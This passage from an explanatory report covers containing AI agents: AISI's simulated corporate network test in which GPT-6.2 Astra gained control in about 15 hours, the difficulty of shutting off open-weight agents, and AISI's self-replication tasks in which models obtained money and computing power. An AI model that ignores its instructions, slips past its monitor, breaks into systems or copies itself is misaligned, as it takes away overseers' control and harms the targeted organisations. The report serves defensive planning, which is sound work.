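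In the 2026 experiments on political conversations, most of the average effect disappeared within months. An operator who wants to change opinion permanently may therefore have to keep contacting people, which gives platforms more chances to notice. But an operator who wants to influence a single vote needs the effect to last only until polling day, and a correction published after that can't affect the result.

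### Containing and stopping agents

If an agent ignores its instructions and its monitor misses this, the next barrier is the security of the systems it tries to enter. AISI's Zero Energy test shows how strong that security would need to be. The simulated company had separate networks for research and management, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software to detect attacks on its computers. AISI had not planted a route for the models to find. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra still took control in a median of 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429.

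Those hours would give a security team, which the test did not include, a chance to respond, but the team would have to be quick. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity six days after the Hugging Face attack ended, and an agent as fast as GPT-6.2 Astra could have finished several such intrusions by then.

Someone also has to be able to switch the agent off. AISI was able to stop its July tests within an hour of the first alert because it was running the agents itself. When a criminal runs an open-weight agent on their own computer, nobody else can switch it off, so only the victims and the companies that carry its traffic can block it.

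An agent that copied itself to other computers would be harder still to stop. AISI tested models on 11 simplified tasks related to this, such as obtaining computing power from a cloud provider. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models from summer 2025 succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were good at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves and keep access to the new machines. AISI thought models were unlikely to copy themselves successfully in real conditions, and had seen no model try it spontaneously. But the tests predate GPT-6 Astra, so they are weak evidence of whether models of its generation would struggle with the same steps.

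Developers are well placed to use a delay for their own agents, since they own the computers and can change the network rules themselves, as OpenAI did during its two-week training pause. But postponing a model's public release doesn't provide this protection, because the July incidents happened during tests by developers and AISI. The pause has to come before the developer or an outside tester runs the agent with access to real systems.

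Other organisations have to prepare for agents that they don't control. If open-weight models are still four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, one could match GPT-6 Astra between about January and April 2027. AISI warns that the past lag doesn't predict whether open models will reproduce the latest jumps in capability, so this could take longer. A company that waited for such a model to appear before strengthening its network would have lost the time it had to prepare.
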